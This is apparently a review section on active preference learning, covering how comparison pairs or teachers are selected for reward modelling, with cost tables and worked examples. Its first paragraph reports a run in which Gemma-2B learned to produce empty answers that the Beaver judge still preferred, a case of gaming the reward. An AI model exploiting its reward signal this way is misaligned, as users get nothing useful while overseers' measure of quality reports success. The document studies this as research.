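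The win rate alone can be misleading. In one run, Gemma-2B learned from Beaver to write shorter and shorter answers. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the judge preferred them to the original model's answers more than 70% of the time.

Selection seemed to prevent such collapses when Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless. With random pairs, its general accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa, with large differences between runs. With selected pairs, it changed by less than half a point under either judge. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar contrast under DeBERTa. But selection did not prevent losses when the models were trained to follow instructions. Under Skywork, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with either method. Under DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points with selected pairs but improved slightly with random ones.

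Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learned most of what they need in pretraining, so almost any pair of their own answers is enough to steer them. This fits Muldrew and colleagues' better results with older, smaller models, but the experiments do not test it directly. The number of labels could also explain the difference in results. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 512 or 768 labels, and the reward-difference rule's lead on film reviews had already shrunk from 6 points to 2.

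Oh and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They used only two datasets and no model larger than 7 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for frontier models. Most importantly, they tested only one way of choosing pairs.

### Other ways to choose

A program that chooses questions by its uncertainty can ask about the same thing repeatedly, as the batch methods for robots showed. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this by also favouring prompts unlike those already in the data. This cut the number of labels needed by 33 to 68% on two datasets of human preferences. Oh and colleagues did not test any method that favours variety in this way.

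Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, published two months before Oh and colleagues' paper, propose asking about pairs whose winner is still unclear. They score a pair by

margin of error − |estimated difference in reward|

Suppose the system estimates that one answer is better than another by 2 points, give or take 1.5, and that the answers in a second pair differ by 0.2, give or take 0.5. A method based only on the margin of error would ask about the first pair, although its winner is already known. Zhao and Jun's score is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so their program asks about the second.

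In theory, this method can need far fewer answers. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs differ by 1 point and the other pair differs by 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method based on the margin of error needs 10,000 answers to find every winner, while this one needs 200. For a more elaborate version, the paper proves that the main part of the number of questions is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method. The constant depends on how large the differences in reward can be.

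They tested the simple version on human comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. On average over 50 runs, it predicted people's preferences more accurately than random choice and four other selection methods. It was also better at picking the best of eight answers to a new prompt, according to two other reward models, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

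These results do not contradict Oh and colleagues', because Zhao and Jun trained only the final layer of a reward model on top of a frozen language model. They also do not show how much a better reward model improves the language model that learns from it. Comparing almost equally good answers may not be the best use of people's time, either. Zhao and Jun want every pair in the right order, but choosing the slightly worse of two such answers does very little harm. Ellis and colleagues value a question by its effect on behaviour, so their approach could ignore most of these pairs.

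### What a saved answer is worth

Suppose an answer costs c, and choosing the question adds k in computing. If selection reaches the same result with a smaller number of questions, it saves money when

share of questions saved > k / (c + k)

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, selection added 172 seconds per cycle on one graphics processor, or about $0.14 at an assumed $3 an hour. The cost per question depends on how many comparisons share a cycle, so the table shows it for one comparison and for 64, the batch size they used in training. The two prices for comparisons are the lowest and highest that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports, and the other two prices are assumptions.

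| Source of the answer | Cost of an answer | Saving needed, one per cycle | Saving needed, 64 per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | $0.001 | 99% | 69% |
| Person, easy comparison | $0.10 | 59% | 2% |
| Person, hard comparison | $0.70 | 17% | 0.3% |
| Person editing for 11 minutes at $30 an hour | $5.50 | 2.5% | 0.04% |

The twentyfold slowdown is therefore a strong objection to selecting questions when an AI judge supplies the labels, but a weak one when people supply them and each cycle includes many questions. Human answers are expensive enough that even a small reduction in their number would pay for the extra computing. A more serious objection is that Oh and colleagues found no consistent improvement from selection for the same number of labels. If selected questions are no more informative than random ones, selection isn't worth the computing cost, however expensive the labels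 are.

The time a person spends waiting for a robot may matter more than the cost of computing. If the user takes 10 seconds to answer and the robot takes 36 seconds to choose each question, as in the driving task, choosing the questions must reduce their number by at least 78% to shorten the session. If the robot takes only 3 seconds to choose, a 23% reduction is enough. The robot can also search for the next question while the user is watching the current one, but it then has to choose without knowing the user's answer to the current question.

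### Ratings and demonstrations

Oh and colleagues tested only comparisons. If their explanation is right, it should partly apply to ratings too, since people would be rating the same varied answers. But selection could help more with ratings, because when most of a model's answers are good, random ratings are mostly high and the system could have predicted them. Daniel and colleagues' robot used a threshold to avoid requesting ratings it could predict, which suggests that deciding when to skip a rating may help more than finding the best one to request. The language-model experiments described here do not test this.

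The explanation hardly applies to demonstrations, because the person writes the answer and the system chooses only the prompt. The entropy step of Muldrew and colleagues' method would still work, but the method would have no pair of answers whose rewards it could compare. Demonstrations are also expensive enough for small savings to matter. In the simulated grids described earlier, choosing where to ask helped when the rewards in different squares were related, but not when they were unrelated. We would need experiments with human writers, rather than results from comparisons, to learn whether prompts for a language model are more like the first case or the second.

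### Choosing whom to ask

A system that can ask several people can also choose whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a less rational person can be more informative than the most reliable one. As with repeated comparisons, this is because the frequency of mistakes shows how strong a preference is.

Consider one comparison of A with B, and two equally likely hypotheses about the difference in their rewards:

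| What the system does not know | Answer from a person with β = 1 | Answer from a person with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether B is better or worse by 1 point | 0.16 bits | over 0.99 bits |
| Whether B is better by 0.5 points or by 2 | 0.07 bits | 0.003 bits |

The reliable person is much better at showing which trajectory wins. Once it is clear that B wins, they will almost certainly pick B whether the difference is 0.5 or 2, so their answer reveals almost nothing about its size. The less reliable person picks B 62% of the time if the difference is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so their answers help distinguish the two.

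Barnett and colleagues' program chooses the person whose answer should bring its belief closest to the true weights. They simulated 21 people with β between 0 and 4 who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and suitability for vegans. Across 100 questions, the program learned more accurate weights than when it always asked the most reliable person or picked someone at random. It asked reliable people first and gradually moved to less reliable ones as it became more certain which restaurants were better.

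The advantage disappears if mistakes do not depend on how close the options are, for example when a distracted person answers at random one time in ten. The method also assumes the program knows everyone's β.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost of asking each person and lets the system decide when to ask. In one example, a program recommends conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, benchmarks 5 and theory 1. One conference has 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6, and another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth only 6, the second conference would be better, by 5.2 to 5.0, even though the three types would rank the same. The program therefore has to learn how much better applications are, but comparisons from a perfectly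 reliable adviser show only the ranking.

Each day, the program either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. It plans several steps ahead, weighing the information an answer would give against the value of a recommendation. In simulations, it collected more reward than programs that asked all their questions at the start, and more than a version that could not choose which professor to ask. The three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The professor with a β of 0.01 picks the better type only 52% of the time, even when comparing applications with theory, and the programs that asked at the start learned their rewards from this professor. Much of the advantage may therefore come from avoiding two nearly useless advisers, which is a simpler benefit than learning from informative mistakes.

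Both studies assume that everyone has the same preferences and that people differ only in how reliably they answer. If people want different things, a program that chooses whom to ask also influences whose preferences the system learns. It may mistake someone's disagreement with the others for error and seldom ask that person.
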